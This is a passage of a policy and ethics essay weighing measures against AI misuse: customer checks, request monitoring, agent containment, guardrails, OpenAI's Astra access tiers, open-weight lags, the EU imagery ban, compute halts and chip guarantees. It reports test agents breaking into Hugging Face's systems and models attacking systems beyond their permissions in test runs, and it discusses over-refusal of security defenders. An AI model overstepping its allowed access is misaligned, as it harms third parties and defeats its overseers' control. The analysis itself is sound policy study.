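The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from use. The Targetedness Ratio is the share of the harm that a measure prevents divided by the share of the benefit that it destroys. If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the measure prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys. For the hypothetical device in the earlier calculation, screening buyers prevented 80% of the harm and destroyed 5% of the benefit, so its Targetedness Ratio was 16, compared with 0.95 for the ban.

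The ratio of malicious to innocent requests that a filter blocks depends heavily on its error rates. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI tool for detecting AI-written text that caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of other text. If a filter for malicious requests were no more accurate, and one request in 1,000 were malicious, then out of a million requests it would block 260 malicious ones and about 90,000 innocent ones. The filter would be worth having only if the average malicious request did at least about 350 times as much harm as the average innocent one did good.

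Customer checks can reduce these mistakes. A developer that knows someone works for a hospital's security team can answer questions it would refuse from a stranger. But checks also burden the people who pass them. R Street's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice*, which opposes an American bill to keep children away from chatbots, objects that every adult user would have to upload an identity document or submit to something like a biometric scan. A developer can avoid much of this burden by leaving ordinary uses open to everyone and checking only the people who want something more dangerous.

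The formula doesn't show who is affected by the remaining mistakes. If a filter blocks 5% of legitimate requests, and nearly all the blocked requests come from security researchers, the total may look acceptable even though the researchers can hardly do their jobs.

### Monitoring their requests

When a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can see how people use it and cut off those who break the rules. Almost everyone it monitors has done nothing wrong, but they lose some privacy and may have their work interrupted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's monitoring may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the suspicious step and carry on, but if another company's software is using the model directly, the task stops.

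Monitoring can be less restrictive than a filter because it can take account of what a user does over time. It might, for example, help a developer distinguish a novelist who asks one alarming question about poison from a poisoner who asks forty. Anderljung and Hazell suggest investigating people who repeatedly produce suspicious results, or reducing their access, instead of relying entirely on a judgement about each request. This should reduce mistakes, but the developer has to keep longer records and connect them to a person, so the novelist gives up some privacy to get her answer.

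Secrecy raises a harder problem. Anderljung and Hazell observe that monitoring often works best when people don't know its details, and sometimes when they don't know it exists, just as speed cameras catch fewer drivers when their locations are known. But on the procedural account of non-domination, power is acceptable only if publicly known rules control it. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. A customer who doesn't know her account is in this group can't get a mistake corrected or tell whether other people get better answers.

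One possible compromise is to follow the example of tax authorities, which publish the rules for taxpayers but not exactly how they detect fraud. A developer could publish what it forbids, tell customers when it has limited their accounts, and explain how to appeal, while keeping secret the signs it uses to detect misuse. Notifying customers would help some criminals, who would learn that they had been noticed and might open another account. That risk seems acceptable for minor misuse because notification lets innocent customers defend themselves, but it is harder to accept if the customer may be planning to shut down a power station.

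Automated monitoring has an advantage over a human inspector. Hamilton discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that algorithms could reduce domination because they have no will of their own and their decisions aren't affected by hunger or bad moods. But Sparks and Jayaram add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, its customers must be able to challenge the decisions. Otherwise, the algorithm may just carry out the wishes of the people who made it. For the same reason, people must be able to challenge monitoring software's decisions to stop their work.

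### Containing agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit security flaws. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing the task OpenAI had assigned them (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Checking customers could not have prevented this, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own test environment.

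Containment limits what an AI agent can reach, for example by cutting it off from the internet or stopping it when it acts outside its instructions. Assuming the agent has no right to roam the internet, this doesn't directly take liberty from anyone. The main objection to impossibility structures is that they deny people the chance to obey a rule for themselves, and a driver may feel insulted by a car designed as if she can't be trusted. That objection doesn't apply to containment, because developers don't owe their software trust.

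Containment slows researchers down, and customers may find that a monitor has halted an agent they left running overnight. But these people chose to run a system that could harm others who made no such choice. Hugging Face was much like the woman whose neighbour shoots at cans. It could have built better defences, but the company running the agent had the stronger duty to contain it, just as the neighbour has the stronger duty to put up a backstop. Containment is therefore easier to justify than the other three measures, and a developer wrongs people if it fails to contain an agent that can break into their computers.

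After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and strengthened its isolation, network controls and monitoring. It also built a test in which a model gets an extremely difficult task and can cheat by attacking nearby systems it has no permission to access. GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing model, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests with its usual safeguards switched off, while the newer model, Astra, never did. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security research. Riley reports that in a similar test it went beyond its permitted limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, and never when OpenAI added safety instructions.

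These are large improvements, but a result of zero doesn't mean the risk is zero. If a model behaved well in all of 3,000 test runs, its true failure rate could still be about one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million tasks. The figures also come from tests that OpenAI designed, and real-world tasks may lead a model to misbehave in ways the designers didn't foresee. A developer needs both containment and training because either could fail. OpenAI treats containment as a second layer of defence and says it can't replace training models to stay within their limits.

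Customer checks raise the worry that a developer will use its control too freely, whereas the worry with containment is that it will use too little. The people who would suffer if a model got out can't inspect the developer's test environment. OpenAI said in August that it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before release. Those evaluations would show outsiders how much damage the model might do if it got out, but not how likely it was to get out.

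### What a developer may refuse to sell

Mills (2024), in *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, argues that developers should build guardrails into their products only to prevent accidental misuse or, when the guardrail is a proportionate means, to prevent people from using the technology to violate others' rights. Mills accepts that guardrails are sometimes morally obligatory, but he thinks that an unrestricted authority to impose them is incompatible with respect for users' freedom, and that some misuse should be tolerated for the sake of liberty.

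The Tang Institute's account of a talk by Mills describes some requests that AI systems have refused. ChatGPT would not help to make an explosive device. Mills's standard easily justifies this refusal, since most people who want to build a bomb at home are a danger to others. The image generator DALL-E would not make adult images. Mills's standard supports this refusal when the image would show a real person who hasn't consented, but not when everyone in it is imaginary. ChatGPT also refused to write a story in which the covid vaccine causes serious health problems. A reader might mistake such a story for news and avoid the vaccine, but writing fiction doesn't normally violate anyone's rights, so the standard seems to favour allowing the request.

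In the talk, Mills also asked whether a guardrail can ever be praiseworthy rather than merely permissible or required. One reason for doubt is that developers may be obliged to prevent the most serious misuse, and when they block something that wrongs nobody, they restrict users for the sake of their own conscience.

One objection to Mills is that a developer could have kept the whole model to itself, so it is hard to see how it wrongs people by selling them a limited version. United States law may support this objection. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that the right to free speech protects a developer's choice of guardrails as a form of editorial control. If so, the government would find it hard to order a company to remove them. But Barthold could be right about the law without refuting Mills, who is making a moral argument about how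 developers should use their authority. A newspaper that prints only letters praising its owner is within its legal rights, but its readers can still complain that it treats them badly.

How much a refusal matters depends on the alternatives. A small company that sells a model for writing children's stories can exclude adult themes without depriving anybody of much. If three companies sell all the best models and refuse the same request, their customers are in nearly the same position as if the government had banned that use, except that they cannot ask a legislature to reverse the decision. The reply that a developer need not sell anything is then much weaker, as it was for the company that owned most of a town's shops.

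Shevlane considers the objection that structured access centralises power in developers' hands. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also doubts that publishing a model would distribute power. In Hohfeld's terms, each person who downloads the model gains a freedom to use it but no power over how anyone else does. Someone afraid of scams gains little from owning the software scammers use. Shevlane compares publishing a model to making handcuffs widely available, which would mostly help the police, because the law already lets them arrest people.

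This is a good argument against treating publication as a cure for domination, but it doesn't make a company's unchecked control acceptable. Somebody has to set up the outside rules before that control can be acceptable. Monteiro (2026) argues that even this may be too little on social media, because rules about procedures and reporting leave the platform in charge. He would give communities of users some authority of their own. In AI, this could mean that a professional body of security researchers decides who qualifies for the most dangerous tools. It would probably understand the work better than a developer's reviewers, but it might be too generous to its own members. Most of the people a misused model would harm are not its users, so they would need a say too.

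### The limits on Astra

In April 2026 OpenAI was moving from limiting what its models could do to verifying who used them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). GPT-6 Astra was a severe test of that approach. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided to release the model generally but reserve its most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers.

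Mills's standard allows the decision's purpose, because breaking into a hospital's computers violates the rights of the hospital and its patients. Whether the limit is proportionate depends on how well it works and what burdens it imposes.

Ordinary customers use the same model as the testers, but with stronger safeguards, so the limit protects people only as well as those safeguards hold. When OpenAI tested Astra with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, the model refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose an attacker could try 20 different tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success. The chance that at least one would work is

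*1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%.*

This overstates the danger, because OpenAI also uses software that looks for abuse and can act against the account. But it shows why refusals need to be backed by monitoring, and why a company that wants to sell a dangerous model widely may find it hard to avoid watching its customers.

The burden falls mainly on people who defend computer systems. OpenAI admitted that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) had already reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates. Riley reports that early work with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity, and Mozilla has fixed many of them. A defender who can't use such a model may leave a flaw for an attacker to find.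 The limit on Astra therefore protects defenders from attack but also denies them one of the best means of protecting themselves, as Huemer said of a gun ban. A gun ban applies to everyone, though, while OpenAI can exempt people it trusts.

OpenAI controls access to some models through a programme called Daybreak, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red covers work such as testing a company's defences by attacking them with permission. According to OpenAI's help page, only organisations can apply for Red, while an individual who wants to join Blue needs a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key, and may still be refused. Riley reported in early November that OpenAI was extending early access to Astra through Blue. But according to the help page, which already covers GPT-6 Cyber, the less guarded version of Astra is still reserved for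 Red.

The page also states that no purchase guarantees access, so a rich criminal cannot simply buy it. But OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. This probably favours a large security firm over a freelancer who maintains a rural clinic's computers, even though the clinic's patients have as much to lose from an attack as anyone else.

On another help page, OpenAI apologises for an error of its own that disrupted some users' access to Daybreak. It tells those who received an email about verification to apply again under the current requirements, and warns that this doesn't guarantee they will regain access. There is no sign of malice, but if a laboratory director cancelled a virologist's badge by mistake and then told her to apply for a new one, she would rightly feel at his mercy. OpenAI could reduce this dependence by restoring access automatically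 after its own mistakes, giving reasons for refusals, and letting someone outside the company hear appeals.

OpenAI's financial interests are a further reason to involve outsiders. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. This gives it a useful incentive to admit good customers, but also an incentive to admit doubtful ones who would pay well. Applicants OpenAI rejects can try its competitors, though those companies have similar controls. Google offered its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first, and Anthropic has a verification programme with three tiers.

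Limiting Astra's cyber features still seems justified, because the possible victims never agreed to the risk and most customers lose little. The case for letting OpenAI alone decide who gets exceptions is much weaker.

### How long the protection lasts

These controls work only while attackers have no equally good model of their own. Anyone can download, run and modify an *open-weight* model, and no provider can check who uses it. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general capability by an average of four months since January. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, reports that recent open-weight models had about the same cyber capability as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap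 had been six to ten months.

If the July estimate held for Astra, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. But *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show, in which case Epoch's four months would become nearly eight. According to the same analysis, private tests may exaggerate the gap if the testers rent open-weight models from companies that run them badly.

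The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, better at offensive cyber tasks than earlier open-weight models but far behind the leading American models. It could not complete the hardest tasks in developing attacks. But its safeguards did not stop the testers from using it to attack systems, so anyone who downloads it can use whatever offensive capabilities it has.

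Delaying attackers' access to a model by a few months can be valuable if defenders use the time well. Suppose that a model like Astra can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that defenders with access to it fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month. If attackers got a comparable open-weight model after four months, about 520 flaws would be left, and after seven months about 320. If strict access rules slowed defenders to 5% a month, about 810 would be left after four months and 700 after seven. On these figures, a provider that kept attackers out for seven months but slowed defenders would leave people less safe than one that kept attackers out for four months and let defenders work quickly.

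OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives a similar reason for the programme, which is to equip trusted defenders before attackers can use AI on a large scale. This is differential technology development in practice, since the restriction gives defenders time to put protections in place first. Relying on this head start also makes weight security more important than the average gap suggests, because a thief who copied Astra's weights would end it that day, perhaps without the defenders knowing.

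Once an open-weight model can do what Astra can, refusing those features to defenders protects hardly anyone, because attackers can download the open-weight model. The refusal then fails the second step of the proportionality test, even if it passed when OpenAI introduced it. Developers should therefore review each limit every few months rather than wait for customers to prove that it has become pointless.

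Open-weight models weaken both the protection against misuse and the provider's power over its customers. The freelancer whom OpenAI turned down can eventually do the same work with a model that nobody can take from her, but by then OpenAI will probably have a stronger one. According to its help page, OpenAI already gives Daybreak Blue members fewer refusals on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but keeps the standard safeguards on newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Each limit may be temporary, but a defender outside the top tier could remain without the best tools for as long as the companies keep improving them.

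## Limits on building, releasing and using AI

OpenAI's access rules protect people only until anyone can download an equally capable model. A government that wants more lasting protection could ban a harmful use of AI, stop developers from publishing model weights, control the chips that models run on, or halt the training of more powerful models. A ban on one use still lets people use the technology for everything else. Without published weights, people can't run or alter a model privately. Chip controls limit who can own the hardware, and a halt to training keeps everyone from getting more powerful models.

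### Banning one use

The European Union has banned some uses of AI while leaving the underlying technology legal. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, describes amendments to the EU's AI Act that came into force on 27 July. The amendments prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. Companies have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

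The ban has three parts, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Companies may not sell an AI system made for creating such content, or one that lacks reasonable safety measures against it. Deployers may not use a system to create it. ("Deployer" is the Act's term for anyone who uses an AI system for more than personal purposes.)

Mill would have let the state ban a poison that people bought only to commit murder, and an app built to undress people in photographs has about as few innocent uses. A general image generator has many innocent uses, and according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a company may sell one if it has adequate technical safeguards. In effect, the restriction requires makers of general tools to protect against misuse. Mills's standard for guardrails would allow this protection, because a sexual image of a real person made without her consent wrongs her.

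The law penalises companies for safeguards that block too little but not for ones that block too much, so a cautious company might refuse to illustrate a leaflet about breast cancer. Lawmakers did narrow the ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that altering existing material doesn't count as manipulation if it exposes no more of anyone's intimate parts and doesn't change the nature of any sexual activity shown, so correcting the lighting in a photograph is presumably legal. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the ban on child abuse material is subject to a "without right" defence under national law, which might cover police officers who have legal authority to handle it. But such exceptions help an honest user only if the company's filter can recognise when they apply.

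The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the ban is meant to address real harms but objects that lawmakers rushed it and bypassed the Act's existing procedure for adding prohibitions. It also objects that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. This is a serious gap if the ban rests on the rights of the people in the images, since a woman in Brazil has the same claim as a woman in Belgium not to be depicted in them.

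### Keeping the weights private

A developer that keeps its weights private is exercising the same right as a laboratory that locks its freezer. A law that forbids every developer to publish weights is a restriction, and many innocent people would lose something. A freelancer who maintains a rural clinic's computers could never get a strong model that no company can take away from her. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to outsiders would lose a way to use AI on its own machines. Researchers could study a model's internals only with the developer's permission.

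Such a law is easy to enforce before publication, because the few companies that can train a leading model are well known. Afterwards, if thousands of people had downloaded a dangerous model, it could become effectively impossible to stop them from using it. Peter Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a few chips can run a model that took thousands of chips to train. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a developer shared its weights with only a small group, the authorities would have some chance of stopping further spread, but they would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy.

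A developer can't take back a published model, so waiting may be better. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would give users 10 units of benefit a month but has a 2% chance of doing serious harm, and that six months of tests would show whether it would. Users would lose 60 units of benefit during the wait, so waiting is worthwhile if the possible harm is above 3,000 units. This argument supports a delay, but not a permanent ban on publishing a model that passes the tests.

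A ban in one country also does little if developers elsewhere publish models of similar strength. As long as open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, an American law would mostly stop American companies from publishing what people will soon be able to download from China. Such a law would do more good if it covered a model years ahead of any other.

### A company's pause and a legal halt

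OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work in August and September 2026. A company that pauses its own work limits only itself. Its customers may wait longer for the next model, but they had no right to it, and nobody has to monitor anyone else. The company can also resume whenever it likes, so the people its models endanger depend on its judgement about when the danger has passed. Rivals may be catching up during the pause, which gives the company a reason to decide sooner that it has.

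A legal halt binds even companies that think their work is safe, and it lasts until a government lifts it. Customers may wait just as long under a voluntary halt. A legal halt differs mainly in that it overrides the developer's own decision and requires the state to be able to find out who is disobeying.

Peter Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, asks what governments would need if they ever decided to restrain AI development. The regime he describes has six elements:

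1. States ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing.
2. Owners of all but small clusters of AI chips move them into monitored data centres.
3. Monitoring equipment checks that nobody is using the chips for forbidden training.
4. Governments track new chips, so that only monitored data centres receive them.
5. Governments limit research that would make the computing threshold useless.
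6. States verify that their rivals are keeping the same rules.

People could keep using existing models, which Barnett doesn't consider catastrophically dangerous. The regime focuses on training because training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and inspectors can find a data centre of that size. It also aims to prevent dangerous models from ever existing, because ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

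AI data centres need monitoring because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. The chips also need tracking, because a developer could otherwise build a hidden data centre.

The limits on research are the most intrusive element, but Barnett thinks a halt of more than a few months would need some such limits. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and he cites estimates that the amount required falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips today and governments don't monitor clusters of ten, the requirement would have to fall a thousandfold before someone could train the model on an unmonitored cluster in the same time. This would take a little over six years at the slowest estimated rate and about 20 months at the fastest. Researchers are also learning to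 spread one training run across many small clusters, which could make the monitoring threshold ineffective sooner.

Barnett suggests that officials might keep track of AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This would be feasible because few people can advance the field. But it differs from monitoring a virus stored in a freezer, because researchers take their ideas home with them. An honest researcher might avoid a permitted topic for fear that her next interviewer would misunderstand it.

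Barnett recommends that governments prepare so that they could impose a halt later, though he doesn't propose an immediate one. They would track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop monitoring equipment and require developers to report what their models can do. He thinks these steps would cost relatively little, and argues that governments should take them early because nobody can tell in advance which development will make a halt impossible.

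Acting early makes sense for steps that are cheap and easy to end, such as a register of large data centres. The case for acting early is weaker when a step changes who controls the technology. For example, Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent computing from large cloud companies. A university that would otherwise have owned its chips would then depend on a company that could refuse its work. He also observes that a government needs largely the same equipment to slow or steer AI development as to stop it. Republicans would want legal limits on the use of that equipment from the start, for the same reason they would object to cameras in every home even before anyone switched them on.

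### Who may have the chips

Barnett's regime would restrain everyone, including the most powerful states. The non-proliferation plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) has a narrower aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, help secure model weights against theft, and encourage companies to detect and block malicious use.

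Most of these limits protect against misuse. An honest company that buys chips loses some privacy about where the chips are, and its customers face screening like that already done by DNA suppliers. The burden is heavier when a government bans exports to a whole country, because the ban affects hospitals there as well as weapons programmes.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain rival great powers. If one state made a dangerous bid for dominance through AI, others could disrupt the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

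Sabotage is like the woman climbing over the fence and taking her neighbour's gun. The state that feels threatened judges the danger for itself, has a reason to exaggerate it, and may start a war. Barnett's regime might also have to use force against a state that broke the rules, but the agreement would define violations in advance, and inspectors could look for them before anybody attacked. Sabotage has the advantage that rivals don't need to agree on anything, which may be why it seems more realistic.

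Another approach is to build the rules into the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* in *Part III* of a series of reports. A small processor attached to an AI chip can produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. Such a chip could block a forbidden training run. If governments required this mechanism in every advanced chip, it would be an impossibility structure in Rich's sense, with the usual problem that it can't allow an exception nobody planned for.

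It would also raise the question of who writes the rules. Aarne and Petrie expect states to fear that the designer has hidden a weakness in the processor. They suggest that two rival blocs could each make a processor, and the device could lock itself if the processors gave different results. Or each bloc could make the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips. But they advise against letting one bloc make the other's guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw might let it restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. A university faces a similar danger on a smaller scale if its own government can change the rules overnight.

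Testing would catch large-scale cheating more reliably than small-scale cheating. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart a random one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a cheat slipped *n* altered devices into production, the chance that inspectors would examine at least one of them is

*1 − 0.999ⁿ*.

For 5,000 devices this is over 99%, for 1,000 it is 63%, and for 50 it is about 5%. Secretly training a leading model would require many altered devices, but stealing a finished model might require only one. Chip controls are therefore better suited to stopping people from creating a dangerous model than from using one, and protecting existing models still depends on securing their weights.

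### Research, speech and property

An AI researcher could object to these limits by appealing to freedom of inquiry, freedom of expression, or her rights over her own equipment. The strength of her objection depends on what the government restricts.

American courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, but haven't given it unlimited protection. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government classed such programs as munitions and required him to get a licence. In 1999 a federal appeal court ruled 2–1 in his favour in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. A different appeal court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange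 ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), judges upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

These rulings suggest that a ban on publishing a paper about training methods would be the hardest of Barnett's measures to defend in an American court. A program that carries out the method would have some protection. Weights are further from ordinary speech, because people don't read them to learn what their developer thinks, although researchers do study them. A training run seems to be conduct, like running an experiment, even if the resulting model writes essays. Barthold's argument that the First Amendment protects a developer's choice of guardrails doesn't obviously extend to a right to train the model.

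The moral argument needn't follow these legal distinctions. A scientist may have as strong an interest in pursuing a question that requires a large experiment as in pursuing one that requires only pen and paper. But other people have more reason to object to the experiment, as in the mousepox case, because it can endanger them before anyone publishes the results.

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) combines the arguments from property and expression. Under the Act, the state may restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes only if doing so is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model laws, has written a version for other states. New Hampshire legislators have proposed adding a similar right to their state's constitution.

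Such laws still allow some limits on computing. A court applying Montana's standard could uphold a limit on a dangerous training run while striking down one on home computers, because the questions it must answer resemble the third step of the proportionality test. The laws mainly make the state produce better evidence before it restricts anyone, as Lord Leggatt wanted British ministers to do. Because federal law overrides state law, Montana could not exempt its data centres from a halt that Congress imposed.

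Owners may also have a claim to compensation. If states stopped trusting the monitoring equipment, Barnett's last resort would be to disconnect the chips while inspectors from rival countries watched. A company that bought the chips for lawful work would then lose nearly all use of them. Its claim would be weaker if it had bought them after the government warned that a halt was likely, or if its own work had made the halt necessary.

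### The cost of waiting

Matthew Barnett, a critic of AI pauses (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*), also objects that delay kills people. Advanced AI might speed up medical research, and he estimates that setting back major discoveries by even ten years could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people alive today.

The size of this loss depends on how much AI would help. In one calculation, Matthew Barnett supposes a 2% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive today, the pause saves about 82 million of them on average. Roughly 63 million people die each year, or 630 million in ten years. If earlier AI would have prevented more than about 13% of those deaths, the pause leads to more deaths than it prevents.

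This counts only people alive now. Many supporters of a pause also count everyone who might live in future if humanity survives, which makes almost any reduction in the risk worth a long delay. Matthew Barnett thinks they give those speculative future lives too much weight. But a supporter can reach the same conclusion without counting future generations. Someone who put the risk at 20% and thought a pause would halve it would expect the pause to save 820 million people alive today.

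His other objection is that a long halt could threaten liberty. Prices would fall and training methods would improve until almost anyone could afford to train a dangerous model, and he thinks that stopping people from doing so might then require a worldwide police state. He also doubts that a temporary halt would stay temporary. In 2011 Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident, and the suspension became part of a permanent withdrawal.

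His own examples include moratoriums that ended, such as the 2014 American pause on funding gain-of-function research, so a halt need not be indefinite. A law could also make the halt expire unless the legislature renewed it. The worry about a police state is harder to answer, because Peter Barnett's regime works only while dangerous training needs equipment that inspectors can find. The research limits are meant to prolong that period. If they failed, a government would have to choose between watching nearly everyone and giving up the halt.

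### People who never agreed to the risk

The objections so far are those of people whom the restrictions would limit or deprive of benefits. Others could reply that they have a claim-right not to be exposed to a serious risk of death they never accepted. If a developer trains a system that might escape its control, people in countries with no AI industry could die because of a decision they had no part in.

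This reply extends the argument about the neighbour who shoots at cans. Defenders of restraint mostly argue on other grounds. Peter Barnett wants governments to keep their options open, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to protect their security. But both supply a premise the reply needs: Barnett says that catastrophically dangerous AI built in any country would threaten the whole world, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state that lost control of its AI would endanger every other state.

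The reply is strongest against training a system that could act dangerously by itself. Huemer's defence of gun owners relied partly on the point that someone must separately decide to misuse a gun, but nobody decided that OpenAI's agents should attack Hugging Face. A developer that trains a far more capable agent without reliable containment creates the danger directly, so it has a weak claim to innocence. A small company that uses an existing model to translate letters creates no such danger and can still object if a halt disrupts its work.

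A claim-right can't rule out every risk, so anyone who gives this reply has to specify which risks are too great. People who disagree about the exact limit might still accept that a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone exceeds it, since that equals about eight million expected deaths. But nobody can measure that chance for a system that doesn't yet exist. As with other new inventions, the burden of proof should shift to the developer when a credible worst case includes the death of most people.

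Patients waiting for a cure never agreed to the halt either. People usually think that a right not to be killed is stronger than a right to be helped, which favours those exposed to the risk. But a government that halts training does more than fail to help the patients, because it stops a company that might have helped them, much as the accomplice in Huemer's example takes away the victim's means of survival. The patients' complaint is serious if the model was likely to produce the cure, and much less so if existing models could do the same research more slowly.

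A claim-right requires the developer to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, not necessarily to halt training. If containment reduced the risk that far, people would have no remaining claim to stop the training. The right justifies a halt only when nobody can show that a milder measure would be enough.

### Whether preventing accidents makes a ban less likely

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, suggests that choosing protection now might make restriction harder later. One way humanity might survive advanced AI is a *cultural plateau*, in which people collectively ban research that makes AI more powerful. Such a ban would need worldwide agreement, even though each country and company wants the benefits of AI. A bad accident might persuade them to agree, so safety work that prevents such accidents could also prevent the ban.

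They imagine that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed enough to halt development, and in 2040 a more powerful system defeats the same measure and destroys humanity. Anyone who finds this plausible should put more effort into *accident leveraging*, which means using an accident to win support for a ban. Such a person might also favour laws that hold developers liable after an accident over licences that try to prevent one.

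Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt that this would bring about a ban. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fault they can fix, a very large one might come too late, and a deceptive system might give no warning before it became powerful enough to succeed.

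Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want people to be ready to press for a ban when an accident happens. This answers the charge of causing harm but leaves a harder question about funding. A foundation that moves its grants from containment research to political campaigning doesn't cause an accident, but may make one more likely. The people in the small city would have a strong complaint if somebody had withdrawn their protection because their deaths might be politically useful.

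Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger about lost jobs, rather than accidents, to build support for a ban on further AI development. Labour movements in many countries might demand one if AI replaced workers quickly enough. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that this strategy, which may involve letting automation speed up, is ethically dubious. But they think it less objectionable than relying on accidents, because people generally accept that firms may replace workers with machines. One objection is that dangerous AI would arrive before the unrest. They reply that widespread automation should come earlier, because investors will keep funding development only if companies first sell products that make money.

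Cappelen and colleagues doubt that resistance to AI would succeed. The Luddites failed to stop textile machines in England, and the best modern example of successful resistance they offer is New Jersey's law against drivers pumping their own petrol. They also argue that unrest in Europe would do little to change policy in China, and that AI would be harder to give up once an economy depended on it.

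The Hugging Face break-in fits the sceptics' view better than the view of those who hope to use accidents to win a ban. OpenAI responded with a pause and stronger containment, treating the problem as one it could fix. A single incident that killed nobody is weak evidence of how governments would react to a disaster. But if only a very bad accident would produce a ban, the case for preventing accidents is stronger, because waiting for one that bad would mean many deaths.

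### Ten measures compared

The table sorts ten measures by their effects. The last column concerns the measure itself and how easily whoever controls it could end it.

| Measure | Who is limited | What innocent people lose | Surveillance needed | Who controls it | How easily it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | Thieves and the developer's staff | Almost nothing | The developer's own systems | Developer | Easily, but stolen weights can't be recovered |
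| Checking customers | Anyone without approval | Some privacy, or access if refused | Identity records | Developer | Easily |
| Monitoring requests | Every customer, indirectly | Privacy and some interrupted work | All requests | Developer | Easily, though old records may remain |
| Containing agents | Software, and the staff who run it | Some speed | The agents' own activity | Developer | Easily |
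| EU ban on intimate and abuse imagery | Sellers and deployers | Some lawful images, if filters overblock | Checks on products | Legislature and regulators | By changing the law |
| Legal ban on publishing weights | Developers and would-be downloaders | Private use and study of strong models | Little before a leak, a great deal after | Legislature | By changing the law |
| Chip tracking and export controls | Buyers and sellers of advanced chips | Some privacy, or the chips themselves | Sales and locations of chips | Governments | Easily, but untracked chips are hard to find again |
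| Hardware guarantees | Owners of advanced chips | Any lawful work the chip wrongly refuses | Chip production and use | Whoever sets the chip's rules | Only if the rules can be updated |
| Developer's own pause | The developer | Earlier access to new models | None | Developer | At any time |
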